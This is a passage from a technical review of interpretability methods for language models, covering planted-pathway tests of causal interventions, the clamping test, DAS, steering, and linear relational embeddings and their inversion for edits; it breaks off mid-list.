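- Distributed: the units spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: the units spread the drive over 128 existing neurons and keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

The silent, hijack and distributed pathways are "unit-visible", because at least one neuron takes a value outside its natural range when they are active.

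Liu and Chen label an intervention by repeating it with the planted units switched off. Suppose a swap makes the model prefer "she" by 4 points. If the model prefers "he" by 1 point once the units are off, the swap was a wrong-mechanism success. If the model still prefers "she" by 1 point, the answer doesn't depend on the pathway, but the pathway supplied 3 of the 4 points. Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathway supplies more than half of the margin.

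### Distance from natural activations

Liu and Chen use these labels to evaluate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 8 and two genuine ones score 2 and 5, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious.

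Liu and Chen tested whether the distance between an edited activation and natural activations at the same site can tell natural from unnatural success. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat approximation of the natural region nearby. On the gender task, both measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every family. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task.

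Successes that worked through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Distance was more useful for finding pathway-dominated cases when failed interventions were included, and the nearest-neighbour measure then scored 0.53 to 0.84. But distance was little help in deciding whether to trust an intervention that had succeeded, which is what researchers usually want to know.

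More elaborate distance measures were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much activations vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), relies on this measure. The library labels an unusual activation pernicious if the patch changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. Almost any successful edit would pass that threshold, so among successful edits the label depends mostly on distance.

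Grant and colleagues suggested taking the part of the edited activation that lies outside the natural region, adding it to other natural activations, and checking whether the output changes. In Liu and Chen's version of this test, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose looking at the later layers instead. They record the range of each MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. They then repeat the intervention and clamp the neurons at the last token, moving any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. They do this one layer at a time, so that each layer works from the clamped results of the one before. The score, which they call the Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is

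(margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin,

with negative values counted as zero. If a swap makes the model prefer "she" by 6 points, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical margin is 4, the score is 1.25. The test needs natural prompts but no labels that say which interventions used a hidden pathway. It also ignores harmless divergence, because a change that has no effect on later neurons gives clamping nothing to undo.

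The table gives the AUROC for unit-visible pathways as a range across the silent, hijack and distributed families. The last column shows results when each layer's activation is projected onto the nearby natural region before clamping.

| Model and task | Clamping, unit-visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
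| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on unit-visible pathways. These pathways were designed to produce the effect the test measures, and Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. In the silent family, clamping switches off the planted units, which is nearly the operation that defines the labels. The in-range family is more informative, but its results were unreliable. Projection helped in the three larger models, but it still did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task.

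The exact figures are also less stable than they appear in the table. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping still did much better than the distance from the nearby natural region, which had an AUROC of 0.26 in the repeat.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

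When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with unit-visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated. The directions DAS found gave the expected answer, but mostly through units that ordinary prompts never activate. High interchange accuracy would therefore have been no evidence of how the model normally produces the pronoun.

Results on the agreement task were more mixed. Pathway-dominated successes made up at most 7% of the total in GPT-2, but 46 to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen think GPT-2's share was low because its natural signal for agreement is strong. DAS used in-range pathways much less, with shares of 6 to 25% on the gender task.

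They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions with the most variation at the site or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the model's real signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from other directions. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, restricted DAS succeeded in 8 to 26% of cases, and at least 76% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

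Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty for unusual activity in the later layers. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Restricted DAS also succeeded less often with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were pathway-dominated. The penalty seems to help only when DAS can reach the model's real signal.

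These experiments show how DAS behaves when a shortcut is present. Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted units powerful, so the percentages don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models.

### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways, and added the indirect object task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. For whole-activation replacement, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS directions mixed with random ones, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task, and none were suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B.

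Restricted DAS also looked mostly sound. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the direction with the most variation and the one that DAS had already found. DAS still succeeded in 24 to 33% of cases, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. Most likely, the model's real signal spans more directions than the two they excluded. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected place isn't necessarily an illusion.

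Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes were suspicious, whether one or four of the highest-variation directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted units to switch off. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself.

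The near-zero rates in unmodified models would mean little if the test could not detect real problems, so Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to interventions in the modified models that were known to have succeeded through the wrong mechanism. It caught 80 to 94% of those that used unit-visible pathways, which push individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways, which do not. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom depend on individual neurons outside their normal range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of normal values.

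The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it does not cover pathways through attention or at other positions. Attention may matter a good deal. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites where swapping a trained direction had a significant effect but swapping the whole activation did not. At these sites, preventing the swaps from changing later attention removed 75% of the total effect. Most of the individual effects were small, so the result is evidence that DAS often produces some unnatural effect, but not that most successful replacements depend on one.

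### Controlling an answer and explaining it

Whether an unnatural success matters depends on the claim it is meant to support. Suppose a direction makes a model place Hamburg in France by activating neurons that no ordinary prompt activates. This still shows that the direction can control the answer, but it doesn't support the claim that the model normally uses the direction to represent location, because those neurons are inactive on ordinary prompts and the model may determine the country in another way. Anyone who relies on the direction for control should still test it in many contexts, because the intervention can also change the model's behaviour in ways that appear only in some of them.

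*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives an example of each kind of success. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state so that it represented a different state, without changing the text. If the model computes from the edited state, the next move should lead to a predictable new state. This happened in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same size. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would not have this effect, so the experiment is good evidence that the model used the edited value as a state.

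Steering gave a different result when a Qwen model changed English verbs from present to past and when a Llama model translated English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change at the steered layer. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the activations at that layer and every later one with natural ones. Vectors reduced to natural size had almost no effect, and replacing the activation at the steered layer alone produced less than 2% of the full replacement's effect. The vectors therefore controlled the answer without recreating the activation that the model normally has at that layer when it performs the task. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results do not show how often steering works this way.

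## Applying a relation's linear map to new subjects

A linear relational embedding (LRE) is a map, with one matrix and one offset, that predicts the model's answer for a single relation, such as "is located in", from the subject's activation. Unlike removal and replacement tests, it leaves the activation unchanged. If a map fitted without Bordeaux or Rome predicts France for Bordeaux and Italy for Rome, the activations must encode location regularly enough for one linear map to recover it.

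### From learned vectors to a language model's activations

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept by a vector and each relation by a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by the relation's matrix should give approximately the vector of the related concept. The paper's simplest example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", with sums that start again at 0 after 9. One solution places the digits 36 degrees apart on a circle and makes "+3" a rotation by 108 degrees. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, so the rotation takes it to 252 degrees, the position of 7. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system completed all 90 correctly.

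In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) described their aim as inferring new instances of a relation. A family-tree task with 112 facts tested this better than arithmetic did. The system answered correctly when 12 facts were left out of training, even when these included both facts about who Colin's aunts were. To do so, it had to work out from the other facts what "aunt" means and where Colin and the two women belong in the tree.

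Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices together, so training could move the vectors to positions that made the relations linear. A language model is trained on text, with no requirement that relations between its activations be linear. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether these relations are linear anyway.

### Deriving the map

Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer. Let o be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the first token of the object. For a prompt such as "Rome is located in the country of", the layers in between compute o from s and the rest of the text. If we hold the rest of the text fixed, o is a function of s, which we write as o = F(s).

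F is nonlinear, but close to any one subject s₀ a linear function approximates it. The approximation uses the Jacobian J, a matrix of slopes whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number in o changes with the j-th number in s. The first-order Taylor expansion is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀].

This is the many-dimensional version of replacing a curve with its tangent line. The result is an affine map, a matrix times s plus a fixed offset. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that the original linear relational embedding had no offset.

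A single subject may be untypical, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight:

- W is the average of the eight Jacobians Jᵢ.
- b is the average of the eight offsets F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

The Jacobian for each subject is computed with the other seven facts placed before it in the prompt as demonstrations, which makes the model more likely to answer with the right kind of word. The averages give the correct map if F's departures from linearity cancel out across subjects, in both value and slope. In practice, scores for most relations stopped improving after about five examples.

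### Why the slope needs scaling

The averaged Jacobian underestimates how much o changes with s. Suppose s and o are single numbers, F is the S-shaped function tanh, and two subjects lie at −1.5 and 1.5. Their outputs are about −0.91 and 0.91, a difference of 1.81. The slope is only 0.18 at both points, so the average slope is also 0.18, which predicts a difference of 3 × 0.18 = 0.54. The actual difference is more than three times as large because the curve is steepest between the subjects.

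Hernandez and colleagues measured the same discrepancy in GPT-J by following F along straight lines between pairs of subjects. For four relations, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. They therefore multiply W by a constant β, which gives the full map:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explains what happens to the answers without this correction. They use a slightly different offset, in which β also multiplies the subtracted term Jᵢsᵢ. The map then becomes the average over the fitting subjects of

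F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ).

The first term is the same for every new subject, and only the second depends on which subject it is. If the second is too small, the shared term decides the answer and the map gives nearly every city the same country. Take a map whose shared term favours France, applied to Rome:

| | Score for France | Score for Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rome's own term | −0.3 | +0.4 |
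| Total with β = 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Total with β = 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Rome's own term points towards Italy in both cases, but it changes the answer only when β is large enough.

### Faithfulness

Hernandez and colleagues measure transfer by faithfulness. For each new subject, they apply the model's decoding step D to the map's output and to the model's own late activation. The map succeeds if the same token t comes first in both:

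argmaxₜ D(LRE(s))ₜ = argmaxₜ D(F(s))ₜ

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this holds. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so the map has to pick out "Italy" from about 50,000 tokens, not just from a list of countries.

In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged over relations was 0.17 with β = 0, 0.43 with β = 1 and 0.59 with β = 2.25, the value the researchers adopted for all relations. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject in a relation, and that answer matched the model's 17% of the time on average.

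### The original results

The experiment covered 47 relations and about 11,000 facts. Of these relations, 26 were factual, 8 concerned common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 were linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb) and 7 concerned stereotypes (such as the gender of an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues tested each map only on facts the model got right, about half of them in GPT-J. They repeated the procedure with 24 random draws of the eight examples used to fit each map and averaged the results.

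Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations, but it varied enormously.

| Relation | Different objects in the dataset | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 56% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% |
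| Person to father | 968 | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% |

No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6% on the chief-executive relation, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. They concluded that models decode some relations almost linearly and others in more complicated ways, which may involve several layers.

The results for capitals, comparatives and past tenses are the most impressive. Every country in the dataset has a different capital, so none of the capitals in the test appeared among the eight fitting examples, and the map can't have succeeded by reusing an answer from those examples or repeating a common one. Predicting an athlete's sport is much easier, because eight examples can easily include all five sports.

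### What the baselines rule out

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four simpler methods, and it did better than all of them in every category of relation.

- Identity: they decoded s directly. If this had worked as well, the object would already have been the top token in the subject's activation, with no need for a relation-specific map.
- Translation: they added a fixed vector to s, the average of o − s over the examples. Its lower score rules out the idea that a relation is just a constant shift, the same from France to Paris as from Italy to Rome.
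- Raw embedding: they applied the LRE method to the subject's vector before the first layer. Its lower score shows that the name's tokens alone are not enough, and that the map relies on what the early layers add.
- Regression: they fitted an ordinary linear regression from s to o on eight examples. Its lower score shows that the Jacobians supply information that eight pairs of activations don't.

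The regression baseline is weak because it has only eight examples to fit thousands of dimensions. The standard least-squares solution can only output combinations of the eight object activations in its training examples, so it is unlikely to produce a ninth capital. Eight Jacobians hold far more information than eight pairs, because each Jacobian contains the model's response to changes in every direction. The comparison therefore shows that the Jacobian method needs few examples, but it doesn't show that regression would fail with more.

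The model might put the capital into the subject's activation only because the prompt includes seven examples of countries and capitals. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues applied the fitted maps to activations from prompts that contained only the subject. The results were similar, so the object must be readable from the subject's activation even when the prompt doesn't indicate the relation.

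### The attribute lens

The same map can be applied to an activation from any text. In a method they call the attribute lens, Hernandez and colleagues choose a relation, apply its LRE to an activation, and decode the result. In one example, they applied the lenses for sports and universities to the same activations and decoded different facts about Bill Bradley, a basketball player who studied at Princeton and later became a senator.

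They tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. One kind states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model got right without the misleading text. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is "England" in this example.

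| | True answer ranked first | True answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood: model's output | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Repeated falsehood: attribute lens | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Instruction to repeat: model's output | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to repeat: attribute lens | 0.63 | 0.78 |

This is good evidence of transfer to a changed context. The ordinary map could still recover London from the activation for "England", even though the preceding text had named Oslo. The comparison has no baseline for answers that are common within a relation, so some of the successes may come from those answers.

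The result is evidence that the lens can read the information from the model, but not that the model uses it, because the model would have output "Oslo" regardless of what the lens found. Nearly all the lens's successes here would also count as failures of faithfulness, since the map's answer differs from the model's.

### From transfer to a claim about the model

High faithfulness supports only the claim that an affine map approximates F well enough to get the top answer right. Even for GPT-J's best relations, the decoding is not exactly linear. If F were affine, its Jacobian would be the same at every subject and β = 1 would be correct. The need for a β of 2.25 shows that the slope changes between subjects.

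Matching a model's top answer is also easier than reproducing its probabilities. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the activation for the sentence alone. For a question about tense, the maps scored above 0.90 for matching the top answers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. But the divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma.

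How researchers obtain a map affects what its success means. An LRE built from Jacobians reflects how the model's output responds to changes in s, so it provides some evidence about what the model uses. A map trained on pairs of subjects and answers is closer to a classifier, and can pick up information that the later layers ignore. However, Valer and colleagues found that the Jacobian method missed linear structure that their trained maps detected, although the two methods used different prompts. Its results also depended heavily on β. A low score for an LRE therefore doesn't prove that no linear map exists.

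Even a successful map may not be specific to its relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. They concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than distinct relations.

Rohweder and colleagues found something similar by replacing or removing a map's matrix. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly. The capital map gave the right capital for 12. When they replaced its matrix W with the one from the largest-city map but kept its own offset, it still gave 12 capitals. The offset alone gave none. For these two relations, the offset seems to determine which kind of city the map returns, while either matrix can supply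 the information about the country.

If a relation's map works on new subjects, the safest conclusion is that one affine map can approximately recover the object from the subject's activation, for subjects like those tested. Testing whether the model relies on this information requires interventions, such as edits computed from the inverted map. Even the first conclusion depends on how researchers score the map.

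### Answers that many subjects share

A map can be faithful without distinguishing between subjects if most of them have the same answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) notes that this happens early in training, when the model predicts the same token very often. The paper therefore prefers the causality score, which measures whether edits computed from the map change the model's answer.

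The simplest check is to compare the map with a constant answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for 28 of the relations in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on three quarters of the facts and tested the maps on the rest, keeping only facts the model got right. Average faithfulness was between 0.53 and 0.56, which was 33 to 37 percentage points higher than the score from always giving the model's most frequent answer in the training portion (about 0.20).

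Average faithfulness across relations can hide relations where the map does no better than a constant answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B which university each of 91 people had attended, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of them. A map that always produced "University" would match the model 59% of the time, and the LRE's faithfulness for this relation was also 0.59.

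Valer and colleagues propose a score that detects uninformative answers before anyone fits a map. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

collapse = 1 − (entropy of the average answer) + (average entropy of the answers)

Suppose the possible answers are France and Italy. If the model is certain of France for every city, the entropy of its average answer and the entropy of each separate answer are both 0, and the score is 1. If it gives each country 50% for every city, both entropies are 1 and the score is again 1. If it is certain of France for half the cities and Italy for the other half, the average answer has an entropy of 1 but each separate answer has an entropy of 0, so the score is 0. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.91 when asked whether sentences were subjective, so a linear map that matched its answers would have shown very little.

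### Scoring by the first token

Faithfulness compares only the first token of the object, so "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights" count as the same answer, as Chanin and colleagues point out. Hernandez and colleagues counted such collisions in their dataset. With GPT-J's tokenizer, 33 of the 47 relations had no collisions, but the names of the 69 universities had only 37 different first tokens, and the names of the 968 fathers had 400.

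Tokenizers can inflate faithfulness scores. Rohweder and colleagues initially obtained perfect faithfulness for presidents' birth years and election years. OLMo's tokenizer treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the map matched the model's output just by predicting a space. After they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

Collisions generally inflate a map's score, so they can't explain why the map for fathers scored only 7%. They also don't seem to cause the overall differences between relations. For a second measure, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all of the object's tokens and calculated how much the map improved the match in direction. Across the 28 relations, this measure correlated with first-token faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90.

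### Settings chosen on the test subjects

The map's accuracy depends heavily on the layer at which researchers choose to read s. For athletes and their sports, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. If researchers choose the layer with the best score on the test subjects, that score will be too high, because they have selected partly for luck.

Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of β for each relation and kept the combination with the highest score on the test subjects. They acknowledge that the resulting score does not estimate faithfulness on new subjects. The problem is worst for relations with few examples. The dataset has 24 countries with capitals, and 16 of them served as demonstrations or fitting examples. The reported faithfulness of 87.5% therefore corresponds to seven of the eight remaining countries.

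Such a figure can be misleading. Suppose six settings each have a true faithfulness of 70% and make their errors independently. Each setting has a 26% chance of getting at least seven of eight countries right, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of the six does. Real settings tend to fail on the same subjects, which reduces the inflation, but trying 36 settings instead of six increases it.

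Hernandez and colleagues fixed β once per model and chose the layer with the best causality score for each relation. Choosing layers by causality leaves less room for inflated faithfulness scores than choosing them by faithfulness, but some inflation is still possible because the two scores were strongly correlated across relations.

### The model's answer and the true answer

Faithfulness measures whether the linear map agrees with the model, whether or not the model is right. Hernandez and colleagues used only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, so in their experiments a map that agreed with the model was also correct. This isn't true of all experiments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 at recognising subjective sentences, slightly below the 0.64 of a baseline that always gave the most common label. Valer and colleagues trained a linear map that matched Llama's own answers with a score of 0.88,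 even though the map was poor at detecting subjective sentences.

Other researchers score their maps against the true answers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained affine maps from the subject's activation to the output-matrix row for the first token of the true object. They trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest. On facts from Wikipedia, the maps ranked the true answer first 53 to 55% of the time across three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Each test included only facts whose true answer was among the model's own top three predictions.

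This is convincing evidence that the objects can be read linearly for new subjects. It is weaker evidence about how the model produces its answers, because the map was trained on the true answers and the model's outputs were used only to select the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as correlational. A study of the model's own processing should use agreement with the model as its main score and separately report the map's results on questions the model gets wrong. If the map reproduces the model's errors, it is tracking the model's computation, but if it gives the true answers, it resembles the attribute lens on baited prompts.

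### Designing a fair test

Most of these problems can be avoided by deciding what each subject is for before fitting anything. With 200 cities, a reasonable division would be:

1. Eight cities serve as demonstrations in the prompts.
2. Another eight supply the Jacobians for W and b. A trained map would need many more.
3. About 60 are for choosing the layer and β.
4. The remaining 124 are for the final score, which the researchers calculate once, after fixing every setting.

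Researchers should split the data into fitting and test sets by subject rather than by fact. If "Rome is located in Italy" is in the fitting set and "Roma is located in Italy" is in the test set, the test subject isn't new. The same applies when researchers fit several relations together, because fitting a map on the language spoken in Rome already uses Rome's activation.

It also helps to keep some objects out of the first three groups. If those groups contain no Italian cities, a correct answer for Rome shows that the map can produce a country that was not an answer in any of them. Relations such as country to capital meet this condition automatically, because each country has a different capital. For relations with only a few objects, such as athlete to sport, researchers should report the score separately for subjects whose answer is not the most common one.

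The final score should be compared with baselines on the same test subjects. One baseline always gives the most common answer in the fitting set. Another uses the raw embedding, which would expose a map that gets the answer from the name, as it could for a product called "Nokia 3310". For trained maps, Valer and colleagues add a third baseline, in which they shuffle the activations among the inputs and retrain. This shows how well a map can do without any real link between activation and answer.

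Small test sets give imprecise scores. A score of 87.5% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points with eight subjects, compared with about 3 with 124. Repeating the experiment with other random draws, as Hernandez and colleagues did 24 times, shows how much the result depends on the choice of fitting examples. But if a relation has only two dozen subjects, repetition doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by having so few, because every draw uses the same ones. Researchers should also report how many facts they discarded because the model got them wrong, since a map tested only on the best-known cities may not work for less familiar ones.

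## Inverting the relation's map to obtain and test a direction

A linear relational embedding can predict a model's answers from information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses the information, Hernandez and colleagues invert the map. They choose a new object, such as France instead of Germany for Hamburg, and calculate the change to Hamburg's activation that would make the map output the new object. Then they make that change and let the model finish its computation. If the model outputs "France", its answer depends on something the edit changed.

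### Solving for the edit

Let s be Hamburg's activation and s′ the activation of Bordeaux. Let o and o′ be the late activations from which the model predicts "Germany" and "France". If the map is accurate for both cities, then

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the offset and leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). Solving for the difference between the subjects gives

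Δs = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Hernandez and colleagues make two changes to this formula. They found that larger edits worked better, so they leave out the factor 1/β, and they replace the inverse of W with a low-rank pseudo-inverse, W†:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

In GPT-J, where β is 2.25, the edit is therefore 2.25 times as large as the map implies. The edit adds Δs to the activation at the subject's last token, at one layer. It succeeds if the new object's first token becomes the model's top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

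Because b cancels, the score tests the matrix W but not the offset.

### Why the inverse has to be low-rank

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one input direction x, stretches it by a factor σ called a singular value, and writes the result along one output direction y:

W = σ₁y₁x₁ᵀ + σ₂y₂x₂ᵀ + …

Inverting W means dividing by each singular value, so the directions that W stretches least dominate the inverse. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the desired change in the output is (1, 0.05). The full inverse gives an edit of (0.1, 0.5). Most of this edit is in the second coordinate, where it changes the output by only 0.05. That change may well be noise, since o and o′ come from different cities and differ in ways unrelated to their countries.

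A pseudo-inverse of rank k inverts only the k largest singular values and ignores the rest:

W† = x₁y₁ᵀ/σ₁ + … + x_k y_kᵀ/σ_k

With k = 1, the edit in the example is (0.1, 0). W maps this to (1, 0), which is almost the wanted change, and the edit is only a fifth as long.

In GPT-J, causality rose with the rank up to about 256 and then declined, but faithfulness stayed stable. This fits the explanation, because faithfulness depends on the forward map, which multiplies weak directions by their small singular values instead of dividing by them. Hernandez and colleagues chose a rank for each relation, such as 68 for capitals and 115 for the countries cities are in. The maximum rank was 4,096.

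### How often the edits work

Causality in GPT-J averaged 0.81 across relations, compared with 0.59 for faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality for each relation, so 0.81 probably somewhat overestimates the causality of new edits.

| Relation | Layer edited | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| City to country | 2 | 44% | 89% |
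| Landmark to country | 6 | 36% | 68% |
| Tool to task | 5 | 29% | 76% |
| Company to chief executive | 6 | 6% | 31% |
| Person to father | 8 | 7% | 28% |
| Star to constellation | 8 | 41% | 27% |

For nearly all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the forward map. Constellations are an exception, and they also stand out in another model, OLMo-7B. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%.

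To judge how well an edit could work, Hernandez and colleagues also replaced Hamburg's whole activation with that of a city in the target country. They call this the oracle because the edit is meant to approximate that city's activation. For the relations they plotted, the inverted map did about as well as the oracle across layers.

An edit might also succeed by writing the answer into the subject's activation, without using the way the model represents countries. Two controls test for this by replacing the subject's activation, one with o′, the late activation that produces "France", and the other with the output-matrix row for "France". The inverted map matched the oracle, but neither control did. This is useful evidence, but both controls also erase everything else in Hamburg's activation, which could itself cause failures. A closer control would add the difference between the rows for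 "France" and "Germany", scaled to the length of the LRE edit.

The edited model also continued to write fluently. After an edit that changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, GPT-J named Google and went on to mention Google Maps. Hernandez and colleagues checked fluency only by reading examples.

### The link between causality and faithfulness

Across relations in GPT-J, causality and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.84. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that when a map can influence the model's predictions, it is also faithful to the model. However, they add in a footnote that the correlation fell to 0.74 when they chose the layer and rank for faithfulness. They had also set β to 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two scores. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58.

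Some correlation is expected because some relations are easier on both measures. Occupation to gender has two possible objects and scores 98% and 100%, while person to father has 968 possible objects and scores 7% and 28%.

The choice of layer matters because an edit at one layer leaves the activations below it unchanged. Attention can already have carried information about Hamburg from those earlier layers to the end of the prompt, and more of it has arrived when the edit is made at a later layer. A map can therefore be faithful at a layer where an edit comes too late to change the output. The oracle also becomes less successful in later layers, so a failed edit is evidence against the map only if the oracle succeeds at the same layer.

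### Why an edit can succeed when the map is inaccurate

The map for the countries of cities matched GPT-J's answer only 44% of the time, but edits computed from it succeeded 89% of the time. To be faithful, the map has to replace all the later layers and produce an output that decodes to the right country. A causal edit only has to move Hamburg's activation close enough to those of French cities for the model's own nonlinear layers to output "France". The edit also starts from values of o and o′ that the model computed, so an error in the map's offset doesn't affect it.

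The tanh example that explained the need for β also shows that an edit can work despite a large error in its size. The two subjects, at −1.5 and 1.5, have outputs 1.81 apart, but the slope at both is only 0.18. Inverting this slope gives an edit of 1.81/0.18, or about 10, which moves the first subject from −1.5 to about 8.5. The edit is more than three times the distance between the subjects, but it still works because tanh is nearly flat around 8.5 and gives 1.00, close to the target of 0.91.

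The edited value of 8.5 is far outside the range of the two subjects, so the edit succeeds by creating an unnatural activation. The same could happen in GPT-J, where the edits are also larger than the map implies. Dividing those edits by β and repeating the test would show whether the extra length is necessary. High causality with low faithfulness is good evidence that the strongest input directions of W influence the answer, but weak evidence that the map describes how the model computes it.

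### Linear relational concepts

An LRE edit applies to one pair of subjects. Chanin and colleagues use the inverted map to construct a reusable direction for each combination of relation and object, such as "located in France". They call it a linear relational concept (LRC) and construct it in three steps:

1. They fit an LRE on 20 prompts, with the objects as evenly represented as possible. The map predicts the average activation over all of the object's tokens, so it can distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". In Llama2-7b it runs from the subject at layer 17 to the object at layer 21, well before the final layer.
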